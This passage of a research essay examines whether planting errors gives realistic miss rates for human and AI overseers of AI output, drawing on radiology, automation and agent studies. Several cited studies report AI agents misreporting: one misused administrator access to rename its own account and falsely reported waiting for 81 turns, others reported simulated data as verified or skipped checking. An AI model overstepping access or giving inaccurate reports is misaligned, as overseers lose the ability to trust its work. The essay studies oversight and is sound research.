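People also demand more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 88% of errors and wrongly flags 27% of correct answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers contain errors, as they might in a study, the reviewer raises about 575 flags, and 77% of them are right. If only 10 do, the reviewer raises about 276 flags, and 3% are right. A reviewer whose flags are nearly always wrong has good reason to become more cautious, which means fewer false alarms but more missed errors. Wolfe found the opposite shift when almost every picture contained a target.

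A third explanation is that people get so used to pressing the "no target" key that they press it by mistake. Fleck and Mitroff reported that the effect vanished when they let people correct their last answer. But Peltier and Becker (2017) note in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that other researchers could not replicate this, and that one of the original researchers later published a study in which the effect appeared.

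### The same mammograms in a clinic and a laboratory

Much of this evidence comes from students looking at artificial pictures. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists doing their own job. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 with a visible cancer and 50 from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. Over nine months they added these, under invented names, to the ordinary screening work of a hospital where 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, with one radiologist reading each case. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one as out of place.

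Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the radiologists in the clinic had missed 30%, or 15 of the 50. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one found each of the other eight, so none was impossible to see. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% versus 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

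Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. The readers also differed. The researchers couldn't control who read which case in the clinic, so they treated the whole practice as a single observer.

The researchers answer some of these worries. They argue that motivation, if it mattered, should have made the radiologists more careful with patients who seemed real, not less. The pattern was the same among the six radiologists who took part in both phases and made 41% of the clinical readings. It also remained after the researchers excluded laboratory readings of cases that the same person had seen in the clinic. They don't rule out workload or interruptions, which could also have raised the miss rate. The 18-point gap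 is therefore best read as the combined effect of leaving the laboratory and rarely seeing cancers.

A cleaner experiment would be very hard to run. Evans and colleagues point out that clinicians would notice at once if even one in ten screening mammograms showed cancer. And a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require radiologists to read thousands of healthy cases.

Kunar reports that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms has brought little benefit in clinics, and that researchers typically tested it on sets of images in which cancer was common. Cancer is rarer in clinics, which is one possible reason among several for the small benefit.

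### Separating skill from caution

Reviewers may miss more errors because they have become worse at telling good work from bad, or only because they have become less willing to flag items. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each item raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, who flags every item above a threshold. Items with errors raise more suspicion on average, but some raise less than some items without errors.

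Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for items with errors and the average for correct items, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that the reviewer flags readily. If H is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate,

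d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

For the clinic, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.20) is −0.84. For the laboratory, z(0.88) is 1.17 and z(0.27) is −0.61. These give the following values.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
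| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion, c | +0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists were more willing to flag a case in the laboratory than in the clinic. If only this criterion had changed, the miss rate would have risen from 12% in the laboratory to about 23% in the clinic, and the false alarm rate would have fallen to about 15%. The other seven points of the increase in misses come from the lower d′. Stopping a search early would lower d′, because a radiologist who never looks at the tumour gets no evidence from it.

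The change in criterion (c) is better supported than the change in sensitivity (d′). Even if we treat every reading as independent, the difference of 0.42 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference of 0.44 in c has a standard error of about 0.15.

Pooling the radiologists' answers also distorts d′. If two radiologists both have a d′ of 1.8, but one is cautious (c = +0.8) and the other flags readily (c = −0.8), their combined detection and false alarm rates give a d′ of only 1.33. The laboratory figures are also averages over six people, so pooling probably lowers both values of d′, but nobody can calculate by how much from the published rates. Wolfe raises another difficulty, that a reader can find one abnormality, miss a second and wrongly mark a third spot in the same medical image. The same can happen when someone checks a long AI-written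 report for errors.

### Laboratory studies that seem to disagree

David Gur and colleagues found in a laboratory study that prevalence made no difference to radiologists' overall accuracy. Evans and colleagues explain that Gur's group measured accuracy by the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. This area is the chance that a reader finds a random diseased case more suspicious than a random healthy one. It doesn't depend on where the reader sets the threshold, so it can stay constant while the miss rate doubles. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as we would expect if the readers had shifted their thresholds.

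In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) found that radiologists missed rare lesions less often than common ones, which is harder to reconcile with the low-prevalence effect. Ten radiologists and ten novices each looked at 2,000 images of lungs. Forty per cent of the images contained a bulla, an air pocket that usually doesn't matter. A type of nodule that can be an early cancer appeared in 8%, and an obvious cancer in 2%. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the bullae, 1.7% of the nodules and 1.5% of the cancers. The novices' miss rates rose from 6.7% for bullae to 11.5% for cancers, but the differences were not significant.

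Nakashima and colleagues suggest that the radiologists took more care over lesions they knew to be serious, and that having to name the lesion, rather than answer yes or no, discouraged automatic "nothing there" answers. The task was also easy, because the lesions were larger than the blood vessels around them and differed in colour. More importantly, half of all the images contained some lesion, so nobody had to look through hundreds of healthy lungs in a row. The experiment therefore shows that a rare type of target can be easy to find when other types are common, but it doesn't show that people stay alert when every type is rare. Checking an AI system that makes frequent small errors and occasional dangerous ones might resemble this experiment more than it resembles breast screening.

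Tests in which errors are common may still help in choosing between reviewers. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students on the same search task at 10% and at 50% prevalence, and scored each student by detection rate minus false alarm rate. The average score was 0.40 at low prevalence and 0.56 at high prevalence, but the two scores had a correlation of 0.67. Students who did well when targets were common also tended to do well when targets were rare. Each test had only 27 targets, so luck probably weakened the correlation.

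### When errors are too rare to be worth finding

People who check less when errors are rare may simply be making a sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to lose as little time as possible overall. Each draft has at most one error. The chance of finding it rises quickly at first and then levels off, as in a search for lost keys. Let T be the average number of minutes needed to find an error, R the minutes needed to repair it, and M the minutes it costs later if nobody finds it. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

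T / (M − R).

With T = 5, R = 10 and M = 600, this threshold is 0.85%. When the AI's original error rate is above the threshold, the best policy is to check until only 0.85% of all drafts still contain an undetected error. The miss rate is then 0.85% divided by the original error rate, so it rises steeply as errors become rarer.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
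| 50% | 20 minutes | 1.7% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8.5% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 42% |
| 0.85% or fewer | None | 100% |

Even though this worker doesn't get tired or careless, a researcher who measured the miss rate at 50% prevalence would predict 1.7% for a job in which the worker ought to miss 42%. The exact figures depend on the assumed shape of the search, but Lijo shows that, for any shape, a worker who believes errors are rarer will never choose to check more.

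Lijo then tested AI reviewers. A language model that reviews each item in a fresh session can't learn from experience that errors are rare, but it can respond to what it is told. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, by looking up lines in company accounts. The prompt set the time lost at three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo stated the true rate, the model checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at 2%, and checked every line in every review at 10% and above.

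In another set of 40 briefs, 12 contained a planted error. Reviewers who knew that the rate was 30% missed none, while those whom Lijo told it was 3% missed nine. Whenever reviewers looked up a line that exposed an error, they corrected it, so the false rate hadn't made them worse at judging evidence. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

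The experiment tested one model with the costs written into its instructions, and Lijo notes that it is not evidence about the low-prevalence effect in people. It does show that one sentence about reliability in an AI reviewer's prompt can change the reviewer's miss rate from 0% to 75%. A seeded-error study of AI overseers should therefore describe the system under review in the same words as the deployed prompt.

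Many human reviewers aren't harmed by the errors they miss, so an employer has to give them an incentive to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and always catches an error, and the employer pays a bonus for every correct answer. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10. The minimum rises to $100 at an error rate of 1%, and to $1,000 at 0.1%. Since nearly all the answers are correct, the employer pays the bonus nearly every time.

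Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that if a reviewer's pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, no pay formula can keep the reviewer working at a bounded cost as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists what a company might rationally do instead, including going without human checks or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, but a radiologist, for example, also has professional pride and fears lawsuits. The model is therefore better for identifying a pressure on reviewers than for forecasting how often they miss errors.

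Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the reviewer's work and paying a bonus for each one found. In the $1 example, if 5% of the items contain a planted error, a $20 bonus is enough, and it costs the employer an average of $1 per item no matter how rarely the AI fails. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones. A study that pays people to find planted errors likewise gives them an incentive to check, which they may not have at work.

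### First failures, bursts and practice

A study can include a realistic number of errors without matching when they occur in deployment. A deployed system's overseer may see months of correct output before the first serious mistake. In most seeded-error studies, the first error comes within minutes, and participants expect more.

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had people monitor an automated system that failed only once. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. This design needs many participants because each one provides a single observation. But it is the only way to measure whether people notice a first failure, because after that they know the system can fail.

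Studies with many failures per person measure something else. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), people supervised a self-steering car in a simulator, and the steering developed a fault without warning in each 15-second trial. When the drivers had no second task, every takeover came before the car reached the edge of the lane. They reacted more slowly to gradual faults, taking about 0.64 seconds longer for each extra second before the car would cross the edge.

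Mole and colleagues worried that drivers would become practised at handling particular faults, so they mixed 24 faults that each occurred once with four that each occurred six times. This made the type of fault less predictable, but every trial still contained a fault. The drivers' reaction times are therefore probably close to the best a supervisor could achieve, and a driver who has gone a thousand miles without a fault may react much more slowly.

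AI agents' errors also come in groups. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes "cascades", in which one error influences several later events. Suppose an agent misreads a file and makes three more mistakes as a result. An overseer who has an independent 30% chance of noticing each mistake has a 76% chance of noticing at least one of the four, and may then trace the rest. If four unrelated errors are instead planted in four separate runs, the overseer is just as likely to miss each error, but will leave about three of the runs uncorrected on average. But if the overseer notices only the third mistake in a cascade, the agent may already have sent an email or deleted data by then.

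The same work lists repeated exposure as a separate problem, because a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to fail. If each step has a 1% chance of an error, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Prevalence is then 1% for an overseer who approves single steps and 63% for one who reviews finished runs. Researchers who want to match a natural error rate first need to know whether the overseer reviews steps or whole runs.

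Some studies plant errors much closer together than they would occur naturally. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them and the worst found 30. Planting errors this densely could help a reviewer, because finding one error is a reason to distrust the rest of the paper. It could also make the reviewer miss later errors. Wolfe describes "satisfaction of search", in which a person who has found one abnormality in an image becomes less likely to report another. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that had only become more willing to criticise would look like one that had become better at finding errors.

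Practice during a study may affect false alarms more than misses. Over four sessions, the novices in the lung experiment cut their false alarms from 9.0% to 2.0%, while their miss rate stayed at about 5%. Nakashima and colleagues think the novices were learning what a healthy lung looks like. The radiologists, who already knew this, did not improve.

Over months or years, reliable AI could have the opposite effect by depriving people of practice. *The Institutional Window* presents a model in which people learn from cases where the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant is

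γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate of learning from failures and γ is the rate at which unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, people must handle half of the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. This is theory, and the rates are hard to measure. If it is roughly right, a miss rate measured when a company introduces an AI system will become too optimistic as its reviewers lose practice.

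### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

If people miss errors because errors are rare, planting more of them might help. Researchers have tried many other remedies for this low-prevalence effect, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at, and most have failed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the pictures. They then added 50 "probe" pictures to a block of 250. Each probe contained a T, and the students saw where it was after answering. The students got better at finding the other, unannounced Ts. Scattering the probes through the block worked about as well as inserting a burst of 50 pictures, half of which contained a T.

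The benefit applied only to targets like the probes. In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested this was because the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the probes. They didn't inspect significantly more of each picture.

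A fourth experiment compared probes with and without feedback. Across both groups, detection of the more frequently probed letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the improvement didn't depend significantly on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making the target seem more common. False alarms were below 2% throughout, too rare for the researchers to calculate d′ and c, so the experiments can't show whether probes improve sensitivity or only lower the threshold for reporting a target. In earlier work that Peltier and Becker describe, bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms as well as detections.

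Probes would also add a lot of work in a job where errors are rare. The scattered probes in the first experiment raised the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%. If an AI system is wrong 1% of the time, a company would have to plant 32 errors for every 100 real items to reach 25%, and its reviewers would spend almost a quarter of their time on the planted errors.

The planted errors in an ordinary seeded-error study probably also train reviewers, unintentionally, to find similar errors. A reviewer who sees 20 planted numerical slips in an afternoon learns to check the numbers, and so finds more of the later slips than a colleague at work would. The same reviewer may get no better at noticing a missing caveat or a misread request. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing detection rates for the first few and last few planted errors, and by including one type of error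 that appears only once.

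## The setting in which an error arises

The third premise of the argument is that the overseer has the same tools, information, time and workload in the study as at work. This premise can be false even when a planted error is an exact copy of a natural one. Whatever causes a natural error may also set off alarms, corrupt the overseer's instruments or lead to further errors. A researcher who plants only the error leaves out these other effects.

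Researchers who study how people supervise automation in aircraft, power plants and cars have argued about this problem for years. Their experiments resemble seeded-error studies because the researchers make something go wrong on purpose and measure how well people cope.

### What counts as a failure of automation

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who run experiments in nuclear control-room simulators, argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that their field is confused about which failures make a suitable test. A narrow definition of automation failure covers only breakdowns of the automated system itself, while a broad one covers any misconception a person has about the automation. They think both definitions limit what models of human performance can explain. They review three aviation safety events that challenge the narrow definition, then propose a taxonomy.

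*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes three main categories in Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy of automation failures. Elementary failures are isolated breakdowns of a component. Systemic failures come from the way equipment, logic and functions interact. The third category covers breakdowns between the automation and the people using it. Skraaning and Jamieson list slips by people and organisations separately.

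On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to stalling. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that designers and test pilots expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist for unwanted nose movements. On the two flights that crashed, the faulty instrument readings that triggered MCAS also caused many alarms and other instrument errors, so the pilots were already busy diagnosing several problems when MCAS began pushing the nose down.

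The pilots' instruments also didn't display the sensor reading, which had indicated a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that anyone watching that reading would have concluded that the sensor was broken.

A simulator exercise that planted only the nose-down movement would test whether pilots knew the checklist. It wouldn't measure how often they could pick out that problem among several others, which is what the crews had to do. Experiments with systemic failures also seem to be rare. Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failure events from research on automated driving into the taxonomy and found only two studies that had used a systemic failure.

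Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that anyone can sort failures so neatly. If several working components combine badly, the fault might lie with the automation or with an organisation that never tested the combination. Chiou would prefer labels that can overlap, which seems sensible for seeded errors too. Recording which part failed, what the overseer could see and what else went wrong is probably more useful than arguing over a single category for each error.

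### The lumberjack effect

The "lumberjack effect", one of the field's most influential findings, depends on what counts as a failure. It is named after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The more of a task people hand to automation, the better the work goes while the automation functions, and the worse it goes when the automation fails. The usual explanation is that people lose situation awareness, their grasp of what the system is doing.

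Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), give the example of software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. With a more automated guide, surgeons should work faster and more accurately, with less effort. But if the guide makes an error, they should do worse than surgeons who had a simpler guide. If the effect is general, a company can't assume that a miss rate measured with an assistant that suggests edits will hold for an agent that does the whole job.

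The evidence comes mainly from a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and others published in 2014. It combined 18 studies and found that more automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness. A study could qualify by measuring either performance after a failure or situation awareness, so the result on failures may come from fewer than 18 studies.

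Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. One of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. In another, which tested air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no relationship with any of six measures. That isn't strong evidence against the effect, because the scoring treated any statistically insignificant difference as a tie. A study too small to detect an effect would get the same score as one with no effect to detect.

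Jamieson and Skraaning also used their own data from eight crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The crews ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. During the scenarios, a valve failed to close. The researchers found no sign that crews with more automation handled the failure worse, and a measure of situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. They concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

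Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections. The most important is that the automation never failed. The stuck valve was part of the plant, and the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect predicts trouble when that system stops working or gives wrong advice. A working system might well help a crew manage a stuck valve, and a more automated one might help more.

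This distinction applies to AI oversight. Suppose a programmer reviews code with an AI assistant that points out suspicious lines. Researchers could plant a bug and leave the assistant working, or plant the same bug and make the assistant overlook it. The first experiment measures how well the programmer and the assistant catch bugs together, and the second measures how well the programmer copes when the assistant fails. A programmer who relies on the assistant's warnings could do well in the first experiment and badly in the second.

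The other objections concern measurement. The situation-awareness questionnaire asked operators how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings of how far they had fallen "out of the loop" did follow the lumberjack pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these little weight. Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the claimed trade-off between normal operation and failure.

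Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, largely accepted the last four objections but rejected the first, because a stuck valve seemed representative of many real automation failures. Endsley added that a valve had stuck in every scenario, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first one. The crews also had no competing tasks to distract them from the procedure. Endsley cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation as evidence that the problem also occurs outside laboratories. More than half of them included a loss of situation awareness. The list shows that professionals can lose track of an automated system, but it leaves out the flights on which pilots coped, so it can't show how much the risk rises with the degree of automation.

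Skraaning and Jamieson answered that no measure of situation awareness is sufficiently validated for work such as running a nuclear plant. That is a fair reply to anyone who singles out their questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire captured what the crews knew when the valve stuck.

Wickens and colleagues have the stronger argument about what the experiment tested. Even if a stuck valve counts as an automation failure in a broad sense, the crews' guide still worked. The null result therefore does not show how professionals would respond to a guide that failed, and the lack of professionals in the meta-analysis is still a serious gap.

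Later evidence supports part of the lumberjack effect without filling that gap. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. For half the students, software separated aircraft that were on course to come too close together, while for the rest it only highlighted pairs that might, and the students decided whether to act. The software handled 24 of 30 such conflicts and missed the same six in both conditions. Here the automation itself failed, and students with the higher degree of automation took longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed.

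Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students about their workload and fatigue every three minutes. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when either was above their own average. The researchers didn't set workload or fatigue, so something else could explain this pattern. Still, the pattern gives some reason to match workload as the third premise requires. A rested reviewer in a quiet laboratory may miss fewer errors than the same person at the end of a busy day.

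### Defects that pass the tests

People who supervise AI coding agents face a similar problem, because an agent can finish a whole task before anybody looks at it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level. Each completed six short tasks with an agent that wrote code directly into a file. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks participants had to run before handing in the work. In the remaining two, it had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem.

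The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They still fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at four or five on a five-point scale.

One task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds. The faulty program ignored refunds, so a $100 charge followed by a $100 refund left a balance of $100 instead of zero. Participants could find the defect by testing that combination, but rerunning the supplied example could miss it. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of those and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed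 two more defects in other ways.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but the failed check may not be why, because the visible and silent defects also differed in content. In the billing task, the silent defect made the program ignore refunds, while the visible one made it return an empty result. Anyone who ran the program with the visible defect on an ordinary example would have seen that something was wrong, even without a failed check. To isolate the effect of the failed check, researchers would have to plant the same defect twice and change only whether the checks caught it.

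People may also be more likely to fix a silent defect if they have just seen a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, two studies that plant the same defects in the same code could get different miss rates because they order their tasks differently.

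The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 9 of 12 billing defects, but only 1 of 12 in a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes into one booking. The rate also rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Neither rate is a good forecast for a programmer at work. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend studying natural failures in larger codebases, with current agents.

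Larger codebases would also change what happens after the error. Each of these defects sat in a single short function that no other work depended on. In a real billing system, the wrong balance might appear on an invoice and in a monthly report. A customer might notice the error on the invoice, which would help the overseer, or a second program might check the balance against the report and wrongly confirm it.

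### How an early error spreads through a run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces such consequences in AI agents. In one example, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code, then download it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

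An overseer who read any one of those 81 reports would have found little wrong with it, because waiting for a colleague is reasonable and the report was true in a sense. The mistakes were much earlier in the log. If researchers planted a sentence about waiting in an otherwise successful run, they would reproduce the last symptom without the false belief that caused it.

The study then analyses 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible another 67% of the run later. In 74 of the runs, agents reused the false information in later steps.

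In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents sometimes retried a step or changed their plan, but no response completely removed the false information. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

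These figures come with two large qualifications. First, a language model annotated the runs, and no people checked how well they agreed with its labels. Earlier work had human labels of the decisive mistake for 88 of the runs, and the model's choice fell within one step of that mistake in 52. The two sets of labels have different purposes, so a mismatch isn't always an error, but the exact percentages should be treated with caution. Second, the sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which an agent made a mistake, noticed the contradiction and still completed its task. The study can therefore show how uncorrected errors survive, but not how often agents correct themselves.

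The easiest way to plant an error in an agent's run is to edit the log of a successful one, but the edit can contradict the agent's later steps. Suppose an agent is organising a meeting for 80 people. It reads that a room holds 60, so it books a second room and tells the guests where to go. Researchers then change the agent's note about the first room's capacity from 60 to 90. Nobody would need a second room if the first held 90 people, so an overseer can find the error by comparing the note with the booking.

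If the agent had misread the capacity as 90 on its own, it would have booked one room and told the user that everybody would fit. Everything in the log would be consistent with the mistake except the web page where the agent read the figure. The wrong note is the same in both cases, but the overseer needs different evidence to find it.

Researchers could instead change the note at the moment the agent writes it and let the run continue. The agent might then book the wrong room, or it might recheck the web page and recover. This reproduces the spread of an error much better, but researchers need working tools or simulated tool responses. Because each run may take a different course, they also no longer know in advance where all the errors after the first will be, and they have to trace the consequences afterwards.

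A run with one planted error may still be too simple. In 34 of the 95 failed runs, a second error with a separate cause also contributed to the failure. Some failures don't start with an agent. A text search of one collection found that a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Planting errors only in the agents' messages would not reproduce that failure.

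### Matching the error without matching its origin

An experiment on language models gives more direct evidence that the origin of an error matters. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to correct their own mistakes by showing them planted ones. They tested three models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku.

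They first trained a version of each model only on correct worked solutions. They then examined the mistakes these models made in multiplication and wrote a program to generate similar ones, such as a forgotten carry or a wrong digit. Next, they trained a second version of each model on solutions, 20% of which contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training rewarded the model only for recognising and correcting the error, not for producing it.

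The imitation was close. Wu and colleagues collected 100 solutions with natural multiplication errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors for the same step. The exact natural error appeared at least once in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. They then cut solutions off immediately after the first error, natural or planted, and had the second version of the model continue. These are some of the results:

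| Model and task | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, multiplication: recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication: recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication: corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku: recognised | 94% | 8% |

The natural errors came from the version trained only on correct solutions, not the version trained on planted errors. Training on planted errors improved overall accuracy in multiplication by less than five percentage points. In Sudoku, two models improved by roughly ten points and the third didn't improve.

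The fall from 94% to 8% is the most striking result, but the multiplication results are better evidence about matching, because multiplication is the only task for which Wu and colleagues measured how well the planted errors covered the natural ones. In Sudoku, the planted errors may have been the wrong kind. For Gemma, the program had reproduced 99% of the natural multiplication errors, and recognition still fell by 63 points.

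Coverage of 99% is a weaker match than it sounds, because an error counted as covered if the program produced it once in 10,000 attempts. The program did produce many of the natural errors much more often, generating the exact mistake more than 15% of the time for about 70% of Qwen's errors. But Qwen still corrected far fewer natural errors than planted ones.

A likely explanation is that the errors were planted at random steps, most of which the model could probably do correctly, whereas natural errors occur at steps where a model goes wrong. Suppose a model always gets the same 900 of 1,000 steps right and the other 100 wrong, and checks its work by repeating each calculation. It would detect about 90% of errors planted at random, because its second calculation would give the right answer, but none of its own errors, because it would make the same mistake again. This would be true even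 if every planted error were exactly what the model would have written had it gone wrong at that step.

This explanation fits some of the models' behaviour. When a model announced a mistake but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the wrong step. The explanation fits Sudoku less well. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because a model can check a move against the rules without finding the move again, but the models were still poor at recognising natural errors. The researchers attribute the problem to errors that depend on their context, but leave the exact mechanism open.

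The experiment was about training, so it doesn't show that seeded errors give a misleading miss rate for every overseer. These models had practised on planted errors from the same program, which probably raised their scores on new ones. The CriticGPT study found a similar advantage after training on inserted bugs. The gap might be much smaller for an overseer without that practice. The same might be true of a person or an unrelated model, because they would find different steps difficult than the system under review does. The results also can't be used to estimate the gap for a current model, which would find these puzzles trivial.

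Researchers who plant errors need to know which mistakes a system makes and which problems and steps produce them. To compare planted and natural errors more fairly, they would plant errors only at steps where the system has gone wrong before, keep the work that led up to each one, and give an untrained overseer both the natural and the planted versions.

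## Consequences, and knowing that it is a test

The fourth premise of the argument is that catching or missing an error has the same consequences in the study as at work, and that nobody behaves differently because it is a test. This combines three things that can vary separately: whether a miss harms the overseer, such as through a lost bonus or a damaged reputation; whether it harms other people's finances or health; and whether the overseer, or the AI system under review, knows that a test is under way.

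A contractor who earns a bonus for each planted error they find has a personal stake in the study, even though a miss can't hurt anyone else. A journal reviewer who doesn't know that a paper's flaws were planted believes that a miss could mislead readers, although the paper will never be published. Overseers' beliefs about the consequences of a miss affect how hard they look, while the actual consequences for other people affect how much harm a given miss rate does.

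### Counting losses instead of errors

A miss rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors a year in a company's invoices. Of these, 980 are minor and cost $10 each if nobody catches them, and 20 are severe and cost $10,000 each. A reviewer who catches 95% of both kinds misses 49 minor errors, which cost $490, and one severe error, which costs $10,000, or about 95% of the total loss.

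The loss is much bigger if the reviewer is worse at finding severe errors, and the overall rate can hide this. Here are two reviewers of the same 1,000 errors:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors missed, of 980 | 40 | 98 |
| Severe errors missed, of 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Overall detection rate | 95% | 90% |
| Loss | $100,400 | $20,980 |

Reviewer B misses twice as many errors as Reviewer A and causes about a fifth of the loss. To compare them properly, a company has to calculate the loss at each level of severity and add the results:

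expected loss = sum over levels of (errors × miss rate × loss per missed error).

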